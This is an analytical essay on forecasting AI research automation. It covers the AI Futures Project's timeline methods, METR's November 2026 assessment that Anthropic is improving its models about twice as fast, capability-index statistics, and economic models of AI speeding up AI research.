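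The other new method uses revenue. The authors estimated how the leading AI company's revenue rises with its models' capability, then guessed how much a company would be earning when it first built an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

### Whether the agreement is independent evidence

Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three methods. Lifland and colleagues called this "a somewhat encouraging sign" of robustness and became somewhat more confident. How much more confident they should be depends on whether one method could have been wrong without the others being wrong too.

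A flaw in METR's tasks wouldn't affect a company's sales, and engineers can say whether AI saves them time without anyone defining a ten-year task. More importantly, a forecast based on labour speed-up instead of time horizons depends much less on the assumption that growth accelerates. If that assumption alone had produced the early dates, switching methods could have pushed the forecast back by a decade or more, but it didn't. This is the best evidence so far that accelerating growth, the assumption titotal mainly criticised, isn't essential to the conclusion.

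In other ways the methods are closely connected. Each one only sets the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. The same model then calculates when a company will reach that level, using the same assumptions about computing power, staff and AI-assisted research. If the old model's two-year error about AI-assisted research had remained, all three dates would have been too early but would still have agreed. The methods also extend trends from the same few years of unusually fast progress, and two of them rely heavily on data from Anthropic, specifically its staff surveys and revenue. If reinforcement learning caused a temporary surge in progress, it probably raised horizons, labour speed-up and revenue together.

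The same people also chose the inputs for every method. Kokotajlo said he had guessed his inputs without working out the resulting dates beforehand. But the authors acknowledged that they might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple speed-up model before choosing his inputs for that method. Their estimates were not all independent either. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months, rather than the 3.5 months he had derived from Anthropic's surveys, partly because he deferred to Lifland and another researcher.

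The authors' overall forecasts from August show how much personal judgement still matters:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowdown. The forecasters said that their earlier forecasts had been unclear on this point, so the old and new dates aren't strictly comparable. All three forecasters used the same model and the same three methods, then adjusted the results for what they thought the model left out. Their medians still differ by more than two years, and Lifland's 90% date is forty years after Kokotajlo's. The three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, but because dates vary much more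 between forecasters, much of that agreement may come from his having chosen the inputs for all three.

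## METR's assessment of Anthropic: one index for the pace of progress

When the AI Futures Project revised its model in August 2026, it had little evidence of how much AI was already speeding up AI research beyond staff surveys, one trial and researchers' impressions. METR published more direct evidence in November. After eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, it estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Most of the public evidence for this estimate comes from a capability index, so the estimate depends on whether a single score can measure ability and whether a one-point gain represents the same improvement at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

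### How a capability index works

New models soon get nearly everything right on an old benchmark, and old models score close to zero on a new one, so no single benchmark can compare models released years apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI uses their method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. It resembles item-response theory, which examiners use to compare people who have sat different tests. The predicted score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

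score = σ(α_b(*C_m* − *D_b*))

where σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses for time horizons. *C_m* is the model's capability, *D_b* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Nobody can observe these quantities directly, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through a third model that shares a benchmark with each of them.

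The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary and have to be set by convention. For example, adding the same number to every capability and difficulty score leaves the predictions unchanged. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. The choice of scale doesn't affect estimates of how many times faster progress has become, because multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the old and new rates by ten.

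Uneven stretching of the scale would do harm. If α is 1, one unit of capability raises a score from 50% to 73%, or from 90% to 96%. The formula treats these as equal gains, but that equality comes from the choice of curve, which amounts to an assumption about how many of a benchmark's tasks are much easier or harder than the rest. Suppose a company's best model scores 50% on a benchmark one year, 80% the next and 95% the year after. Whether progress sped up depends on the assumed spread of difficulty:

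| Assumed spread of task difficulty | Second year's gain as a multiple of the first |
|---|---|
| Normal (bell curve) | 0.95 |
| Logistic (the formula above) | 1.12 |
| Cauchy (many extremely easy and hard tasks) | 3.6 |

The Cauchy curve is an extreme choice, and a real index is less sensitive to the choice of curve than this example suggests. Models near the top of one benchmark are usually in the middle range of a harder one, where the three curves differ less. This protection weakens when no harder benchmark is available. Ho and colleagues also suspect that their method overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had yet done well. The index is least certain at the top of its scale, where any recent acceleration has to be measured.

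### Whether one number is enough

Ho and colleagues assume for simplicity that a single number can capture a model's capabilities, though they write that this "is of course not the case". The assumption works better than that caveat suggests. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their formula accounts for an average of 81% of the variation. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) fitted a similar model to a different collection of results and found a median correlation of 0.88 between predicted and actual scores across the tests, with none below 0.70. Ho and colleagues' index also predicts METR's time horizons better than most individual benchmarks do.

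However, some of this agreement is to be expected. A model from 2023 does worse than one from 2025 at nearly everything, so one number will explain most of the difference between them, even if models released in the same year have quite different strengths. Specialisation matters more for METR's question, which concerns one company over about a year. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and that several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

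The choice of benchmarks can therefore change how fast a company seems to be improving. Anthropic computes its own version of the index (AECI) from both internal and external benchmarks. AECI and Epoch's index showed different progress in early 2026, and Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, couldn't get a clear explanation. His best guess was that AECI contains more coding and more tasks that a model works through alone, while mathematics has more influence on the top of Epoch's index. He would watch AECI, because coding matters more for whether AI can speed up its own development. That is a good reason to prefer it for this purpose, but if AECI does emphasize coding, a rise may reflect a company concentrating on software, with less progress elsewhere.

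### What METR measured

A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The team didn't ask to try the unreleased models, but it did get those models' scores and the dates when most employees could start using them, which outsiders can't learn from public launches.

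Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate wouldn't have surprised them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left the qualification about tasks out of its summary, which described the company as developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* had already warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

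In METR's main analysis, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post that re-examines METR's graph, gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year.

### Choices that move the estimate

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out. It leaves out the choices that METR made in the analysis, so 1.5 is not a floor. METR and others tried several alternatives:

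| Analysis of AECI | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Before the newest internal models were added | about 1.7 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
| One-off jump allowed at Claude Mythos Preview (dprkay) | 1.63 |
| Change of pace ten weeks after an early Mythos Preview (dprkay) | 1.69 |

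Brinsa attributes the widest range of estimates, from almost no acceleration to nearly threefold, to the assumed spread of task difficulty, the same assumption that led to different answers in the example above. METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. It also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so better data on today's models might not show which alternative is right.

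Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models alone could fit a single jump in progress, with Claude Mythos Preview, and an otherwise unchanged pace. Suppose AECI rose by 15 points a year throughout, apart from one jump of six points. It would gain 21 points in the year of the jump, 1.4 times the old rate, and then go back to 15. Extrapolating from the 21 would overestimate later progress. The unreleased models are evidence against this explanation, because their scores kept rising after the jump, and including them raised the estimated pace from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the old rate. Even so, when dprkay allowed for both a jump and a lasting change of pace, the estimate of the lasting change was 1.63 times. These are rough fits that dprkay had an AI model draw on METR's graph, but they show that progress can have lastingly accelerated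 by less than the headline figure.

Moving the break date later raises the estimate of the current pace if nothing else changes. Growth at 1.9 times the old rate for a year produces the same total as six months at the old rate followed by six months at 2.8 times that rate. So if the change came in April 2026, the current pace is higher than METR's figure. Dprkay got a lower figure with a later break, which shows that the result also depends on the other choices. Dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2 times.

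METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case pooling the developers could be misleading. These explanations cast doubt on different figures, and the index can't be used to tell which is right.

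A doubling also depends on the earlier pace it is measured against. Brinsa notes that Anthropic progressed relatively slowly for a stretch before late 2025, which could exaggerate the later increase. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models, which they train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that this was mostly an acceleration at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's trend steepened only in late 2025, by a similar factor. Anthropic may have gotten the same benefit from the same training method later.

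If so, METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its slow years. The 1.9 figure could still be correct for Anthropic, but a forecaster who applied it to the whole industry would count one improvement twice. METR's view that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025 is consistent with this explanation. A further acceleration during 2026, if there was one, would fit it less well. Most of the alternatives above lower the estimate, so the public evidence supports a real acceleration, but a full doubling looks somewhat too high.

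### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

An index can show that models are improving faster, but not why. METR guesses that most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, is due to AI. This figure is a judgement that METR calls substantially uncertain, and it can't be derived by curve fitting.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. New training methods, better data and more researchers remain possible causes. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI. According to dprkay, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a factor other than AI, but the published report redacts what it was.

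AI's contribution to the pace of progress is the increase in pace multiplied by AI's share of that increase. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI adds 80% to the old pace, and Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times the old pace without it. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast and AI accounts for half of the increase, AI adds just 20%. A forecaster who reads "AI has doubled the pace of research" would miss the uncertainty in both estimates. A company could measure AI's share directly by taking the tools away from some research teams for several months, but no company in a race is likely to do that.

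### What the redactions leave for others to check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR had the right to disclose when Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It said it wanted to prevent confidential information from speeding up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

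Outsiders can still challenge the index, and within days of publication forum users had redrawn the trend lines and proposed another explanation for them. But outsiders can't check why most of METR's team settled on 2 when other analyses of the index gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and they can't check the 80% at all. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, accepts the conclusion but notes that the reasons for crediting AI are redacted. She works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment and hadn't seen the full version.

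Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second team with the same access might reach a different conclusion, and the public would have no way to judge which team was right.

In an earlier review, METR (2026) used its access to evidence to examine a risk report that Anthropic had written in February, and found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the report's conclusion but judged the evidence inadequate. Readers of the November assessment can't check the redacted parts for similar mistakes. METR took no payment from Anthropic and kept control of its conclusions, which is some reassurance, but it acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions.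 It also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic before or during the work and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's contribution.

These limits matter because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for the pace of progress. As Cotra describes it, reaching the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and that AI be a plausible cause. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

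Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The index is reasonable for detecting that progress has sped up, but it is too imprecise to distinguish 1.9 from 2.1, so a rule with a cutoff of exactly 2 lets whoever chooses the analysis determine the outcome.

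### Surveys, trials and other measures

The easiest alternative is to ask researchers how much AI helps them. Respondents to Anthropic's April 2026 survey reported a fourfold labour speed-up. By October, the figure was about twelvefold in informal polls where employees voted with emoji, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Relying on a survey means assuming that people can judge how long their work would have taken without AI. In its review of the February report, METR doubted this, citing its own research on similar surveys. It also criticised the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options.

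A trial measures how long developers take with and without AI, so it doesn't rely on their impressions, but its result generalizes only if the people and tasks in it are typical. The participants in METR's trial, published in February 2026, were not typical because AI enthusiasts tended not to take part, so its range of 1.04 to 1.2 is probably too low. The trial also took place before Anthropic's staff had Mythos-class models for much of their work, so some of the gap between 1.2 and 12 may be real change.

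Neither method measures what METR's index measures. Researchers who write code four times as fast may still have to wait for a computer to run their experiments. Cotra connects the two with a simple model. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms, and finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two sources of progress contribute equally, and labour and experiments also matter equally for finding algorithms, a labour speed-up of *L* changes the overall pace by a factor of

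½ + ½√*L*

Doubling the pace then takes a ninefold speed-up, since √9 is 3. Applied to the surveys and the trial, the formula gives:

| Measure | Labour speed-up | Implied pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trial | 1.04 to 1.2 | 1.01 to 1.05 |
| Anthropic's April survey | 4 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic's October polls | 12 | 2.2 |

Cotra thinks the true requirement for doubling the pace of progress is now around tenfold, because faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. She notes that this closely matches the twelvefold figure from the polls, but the match is weak support because others convert labour into progress very differently. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the requirement at about fivefold, while Anthropic said it would take roughly ten times the speed-up it observed, or about fortyfold. By Anthropic's estimate,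 a twelvefold gain would fall well short of doubling the pace.

Spending on AI is easier to record. Using a graph from OpenAI, dprkay estimates that one of the company's heavier users, the researcher at the 90th percentile, used $7,500 of AI a day on 15 August 2026, probably at list prices, twice as much as on 10 July. Treating such growth as a speed-up assumes that each extra dollar buys as much useful research as the last.

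A company could also track the share of research tasks that its agents finish alone. If that share doubled within a few months, treating the change as progress would assume that the tasks had stayed equally hard. The share would understate progress if staff gave the agents harder work as the models improved, and overstate it if staff learned which tasks to keep for themselves. An average would also hide which tasks the agents still fail, and those tasks may limit the pace of research.

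A capability index could rise at a steady rate even if AI were doing a growing share of the work, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. If a point on the index always represents the same amount of progress, a steady rise rules out a large acceleration, but progress might still have slowed without AI.

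## Models of AI speeding up AI research

If each improvement to AI is harder to find than the last, AI has to do more and more of the research just to keep progress at its present pace. To turn an acceleration like Anthropic's into a date, forecasters therefore use models of a feedback loop, in which better AI does more research and the research produces better AI. The same equations can produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI far outstrips people within months or a few years, or a burst of progress that soon fades. The outcome depends mostly on two numbers that nobody has measured well: the return on research effort, and how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power.

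### When the loop speeds up

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the loop with a growth equation from economics. Slightly rearranged, it is

*g* = θ × *F*^λ × *A*^(−δ)

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, *g* is its growth rate, *F* is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent δ sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If δ is 1, doubling *A* halves the growth rate that the same effort produces. The first AI 2027 model had no term for ideas getting harder to find.

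Now suppose that AI can do everything a human researcher does. Doubling software efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so *F* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ − δ). Growth speeds up if λ is larger than δ and slows down if λ is smaller. Forecasters usually express this as a ratio, the returns parameter *r* = λ/δ, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

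| *r* | Second doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 38 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 148 months |

With *r* at 1.2, the equation fits infinitely many doublings into 55 months, much as the accelerating curve in AI 2027 did. Real software must reach physical limits before then, but the table shows that a modest difference in *r* greatly changes the equation's results. Whitfill and Wu cite a 2024 survey by Ege Erdil and colleagues, which found it possible that *r* is above 1 but got mixed results from different fields.

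If *r* were below 1, AI's own contribution would fade, but progress would continue because companies would still be adding chips and staff. Cotra points out that the speed-up from AI has to keep increasing to hold a faster pace, because the human workforce grows only at about its old rate.

### How far labour can replace computing power

The calculation above assumes that twice the labour means twice the research effort. But AI researchers test ideas by running experiments, which need chips, and a company with ten times the labour doesn't automatically have ten times the chips. Economists describe such trade-offs with the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula for it. With equal weights on computing power for experiments (*K*) and labour (*L*), the formula is

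*F* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε

If *K* and *L* both start at 1, research effort is 1. The table shows how research effort changes when labour increases and computing power stays the same.

| Elasticity | Effort with ten times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | no limit |
| 0.89 | 2.9 | about 300 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

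When the elasticity is 1, the formula becomes √(*K* × *L*), which is where the square root in Cotra's calculation comes from. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. Below 1, they are complements, and adding labour can't raise research effort past a limit set by the amount of computing power.

The elasticity also changes how large *r* has to be. If the elasticity is above 1, an *r* above 1 is still enough for growth to speed up eventually. If it is exactly 1, *r* has to exceed 1 divided by labour's weight, which is 2 with equal weights. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a similar equation for technology in general and gives labour a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70% of research and development spending. That weight would lower the threshold to about 1.4. If the elasticity is below 1, no value of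 *r* is enough in the long run unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a constant human staff could then cause an explosion without any help from AI.

### The bottleneck objection

The row for 0.5 matches Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that limits the gain from speeding up one part of a process. Suppose a research project spends half its time on thinking and coding and the other half waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its former time, a speed-up of about 1.8. Even infinitely fast thinking and coding would only double the pace. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion argue that AI research is like this, because each idea eventually needs an expensive experiment to test it.

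One reply is that extra labour can reduce the time spent waiting. Whitfill and Wu note that it can go into designing experiments more carefully, choosing between them better and running small ones first. If better judgement halved the number of experiments needed in the example, the project would take 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 of its former time, a speed-up of 3.3. The AI Futures Project calls this kind of judgement "research taste".

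Another version of the objection concerns tasks that only people can do. If those make up 20% of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research goes five times faster at most. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, this share can change too, because better technology both gets more research out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that need a human. Cutting that share from 20% to 5% raises the maximum speedup from five times to twenty. The model addresses the objection about human labour but not the one about chips, because it leaves out the computing power that experiments use.

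Removing one bottleneck can also expose another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists bottlenecks in human labour, data, and computing power for experiments, training and running the AI researchers. Under Amdahl's law, any of these could limit the overall speedup, although some economists think that algorithmic progress mostly makes better use of existing data and so relieves the data shortage.

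### What AI companies' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu estimated how well computing power substitutes for labour in AI research, using 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages over that period. The more easily a company can replace labour with computing power, the more its computing power per employee should rise in response. A 1% increase in wages relative to the price of computing power was associated with 2.58% more research computing power per employee. An elasticity of substitution this high makes labour and computing power strong substitutes.

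The second version of the model changed one assumption, replacing raw computing power as an input with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest model. The largest models grew enormously over those years, so a researcher who wants to know whether an idea works at that scale needs a much larger experiment than in 2014. This change meant adding training compute to the regression, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

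Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two. They have better data for the first version, but if it were correct, adding training compute should not have changed the estimate, and it did. This is not strong evidence against the first version, because the data on research computing power aren't real measurements. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing power as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. This assumption makes the number of large experiments a company can run constant. Once training compute is in the regression, only changes in headcount are left to determine the elasticity, and the headcounts include sales and office staff. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed much.

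The first estimate is also uncertain. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49 (standard error 0.67), and calculating the price of computing power another way lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is below 1, the threshold that decides in their theory whether an explosion is possible. The threshold matters less for a forecast than the theory suggests, because at 0.89 ten times the labour still raises research effort 2.9-fold, nearly as much as at 1, and the ceiling on research effort is too far off to matter for years. But the data can't rule out an elasticity near zero, which would change the forecast completely.

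### What the models hold fixed

Larger forecasting models include this loop in a projection for the whole industry. The AI Futures Project describes two of them, Tom Davidson's takeoff model and Epoch AI's GATE, as successors to Cotra's biological anchors. Both base the computing power needed for human-level AI on a comparison with the brain. They divide research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and assume a gap between the effective compute AI needs to do 20% of them and the amount it needs to do them all. As AI takes over tasks, research speeds up and the remaining gap closes sooner, but the total size of the gap is an input that the model never changes. With its central settings, GATE forecasts human-level AI in 2034, six years earlier than Davidson's model did with its original settings.

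The AI Futures Model bases its forecast on trends in measured abilities instead of on the brain, and it tracks coding and research taste instead of a long list of tasks. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but as chips become the limit, further gains in coding help less and less. In the model's fastest scenarios, growth then continues through research taste alone, as AI gets more out of each experiment. That requires taste to improve faster than ideas get harder to find, which is another form of the question about *r*.

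Unlike Davidson's model and GATE, the AI Futures Model leaves out AI's help with hardware research. It also leaves out chip production and automation in the wider economy, and it assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Computing power follows a fixed projection, however fast AI improves. These simplifications can bias the forecast in opposite directions. In December 2025 Lifland put the chance of superintelligence within three years of automated coding at 60%, compared with the model's 43%, mainly because the model leaves out hardware and economic automation. His median date for automated coding was a year and a half later than the model's, partly because data might run short. Whitfill and Wu's model holds more fixed than the other models, including all computing power and all human staff. That is reasonable for asking whether software alone could cause an explosion,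 but poor for forecasting a date, because companies keep buying chips.

### The test of November 2026

Models like these can rarely be tested before AI automates research, but the AI Futures Model also predicts how much AI speeds up progress along the way. METR's assessment of Anthropic supplied a figure to compare with that prediction. In response to the assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. This matches METR's figures, which put the acceleration at 1.9-fold and credit 80% of the increase to AI, since 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7.

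Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the group, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All three August methods relied on the same account of AI-assisted research. If METR is right, that account was wrong and made the forecast dates too late.

The original AI 2027 scenario was closer. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese press report on the new forecast, the forecasters reconstructed the scenario with their model and found that it reached a 1.7-fold speed-up in about April 2027, five months after Anthropic appears to have done so. In late 2025 they had pushed back their model's date for full coding automation by about three to five years, largely because they expected less help from AI before then. The new figure suggests that they lowered their estimate of that help too far.

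Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's parameters and structure, but called the analysis "highly preliminary" and reached no strong conclusion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, offers a way to narrow the search by dividing the loop into three links. Better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in capability seems to have brought a large increase in labour. The third may be stronger too, since new training methods made progress easier. He argues that anyone who doubts AI's role in the acceleration should raise their estimate of the third link more, because something must have sped up progress.

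Davidson changed his mind least about the second link, which bottlenecks would weaken. He thinks a doubling of the pace through extra labour rules out the strongest bottleneck views, but that computing power could still run short later. The figures above support ruling out those views if half of progress comes from algorithms and half from training compute. A 1.7-fold overall speed-up then requires algorithms to improve 2.4 times as fast. With equal weights on labour and compute and an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double the research effort, so a bottleneck that strong would have prevented the 2.4-fold speed-up. Davidson also warns that many new algorithms might only work at larger scales, in which case research would slow without ever larger training runs.

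This argument fails if Anthropic also gave its researchers many more chips, because more chips would explain faster progress without strengthening any of Davidson's three links. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers such growth very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power.

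Tadepalli estimates the effect with a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. In that model, doubling experimental computing power relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no change in AI's help. That is about a quarter of the increase METR measured. Computing power would have to be much further above trend to explain most of the acceleration, but even a quarter would make the 80% attributed to AI look too high.

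### Whether researchers are seven times faster

Tadepalli also objects to what a large AI-driven speed-up implies about researchers. In Greenblatt's model, AI has to make each researcher about seven times faster to speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.6. Tadepalli calculates that a company in this position would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up its best AI. The first figure is so high because adding researchers helps less than making them faster. If it takes four times as many researchers to match a doubling of speed, it takes 49 times as many to match a sevenfold increase, so a company with the AI could keep only one in 49 of its researchers and progress as fast as it would with all of them and no AI.

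Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would accept this trade. When OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question, the median researcher was willing to give up about 40% of headcount or 30% of the team's computing power to keep current models. By the same reasoning, this answer implies a labour speed-up of only a factor of 1.3, which would make overall progress about 1.1 times as fast.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenAI asked about current models relative to GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, rather than relative to no AI, so the answers leave out whatever help GPT-5.2 gave. OpenAI's researchers may also get less from AI than Anthropic's do. Still, OpenAI's question is better than asking people how many times faster they feel, because it makes them think about what they would give up. Cotra accepts the implication that Tadepalli finds absurd. She compares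 a tenfold speed-up to living ten days for every day that passes outside, and thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have matched it by hiring any number of people.

Tadepalli's own figures don't fully explain the acceleration either. Multiplying 1.24 for computing power by 1.12, the upper estimate from the OpenAI survey, gives about 1.4. That matches the acceleration METR found when it included models from all developers, but is well below 1.9. Tadepalli expects AI's true contribution to be somewhat higher than the survey implies. nostalgebraist would attribute the gap to Anthropic's late adoption of reasoning training. He also notes that the pace of progress at the industry's leading edge hasn't doubled twice, as it should have if AI assistance had added a second acceleration to the one in 2024.

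### Keeping the simulations that fit

Lifland and colleagues didn't rebuild their model after the miss. They kept its inputs and ranges, ran it many times as before, and discarded every simulated path on which AI's contribution in November 2026 didn't match 1.7. The milestone they forecast is the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. They compared the filtered model with several simpler methods:

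| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered for 1.7 in November | February 2027 |
| The same, also filtered for 1.2 in May | later |
| Research taste, extended at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Share of research tasks Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| AI's help with research per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Labour speed-up reported by staff | mid-2028 |

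All the authors concluded that the milestone would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Three months earlier, the author who expected it soonest had given it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. The authors also gave a 35–65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist by the end of 2027.

Forecasters should discard futures that no longer fit what they learn about the present, as weather services do with new observations, but the filter wrongly treats 1.7 as an observation. Even if AI's share of the acceleration were exactly 80%, its contribution could be anything from about 1.2 to 2.6 over METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the acceleration. According to 凤凰网, the authors acknowledge that the public evidence for the 1.7 is much thinner than for the measured rise in scores.

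A surprising result from an uncertain measurement should raise doubts about the measurement as well as the model. Suppose someone trusted Kokotajlo's August forecast and gave a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7. Suppose also that a report like METR's is seven times as likely if the true speed-up is that high as if it is lower. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities, then raises the 4% to 23%. The report would have to be about 25 times as likely, rather than seven, to raise it to 50%. Filtering the simulations for 1.7 amounts to setting the probability at 100%.

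In the authors' defence, nobody had reason to trust the August forecast that much. They had already found large errors in its predecessor, and a reader who thought the model might well be wrong again would have started above 4%. The simpler methods also give 2027 or 2028 without the filter. But most of them use recent data from Anthropic, so a temporary surge there would have made all of their dates too early. The labour speed-up, which the authors called their favourite method in August, now gives the latest date.

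The filter also selects unusual paths. Fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's simulations reached the new figure, and in those that did, several inputs tended to be extreme at once. On the median surviving path, AI already matched the research taste of a typical human researcher in September 2026. METR's tests of judgement offer little support for that, since its staff rated even one of the best models only borderline at designing useful evaluations. The surviving paths also tended to show explosive growth in the autumn of 2026, which is why adding a second condition, a speed-up of 1.2 in May, made the forecast later. A single number measures how much AI is helping now but not how fast that help is growing, and the forecast date depends on both.

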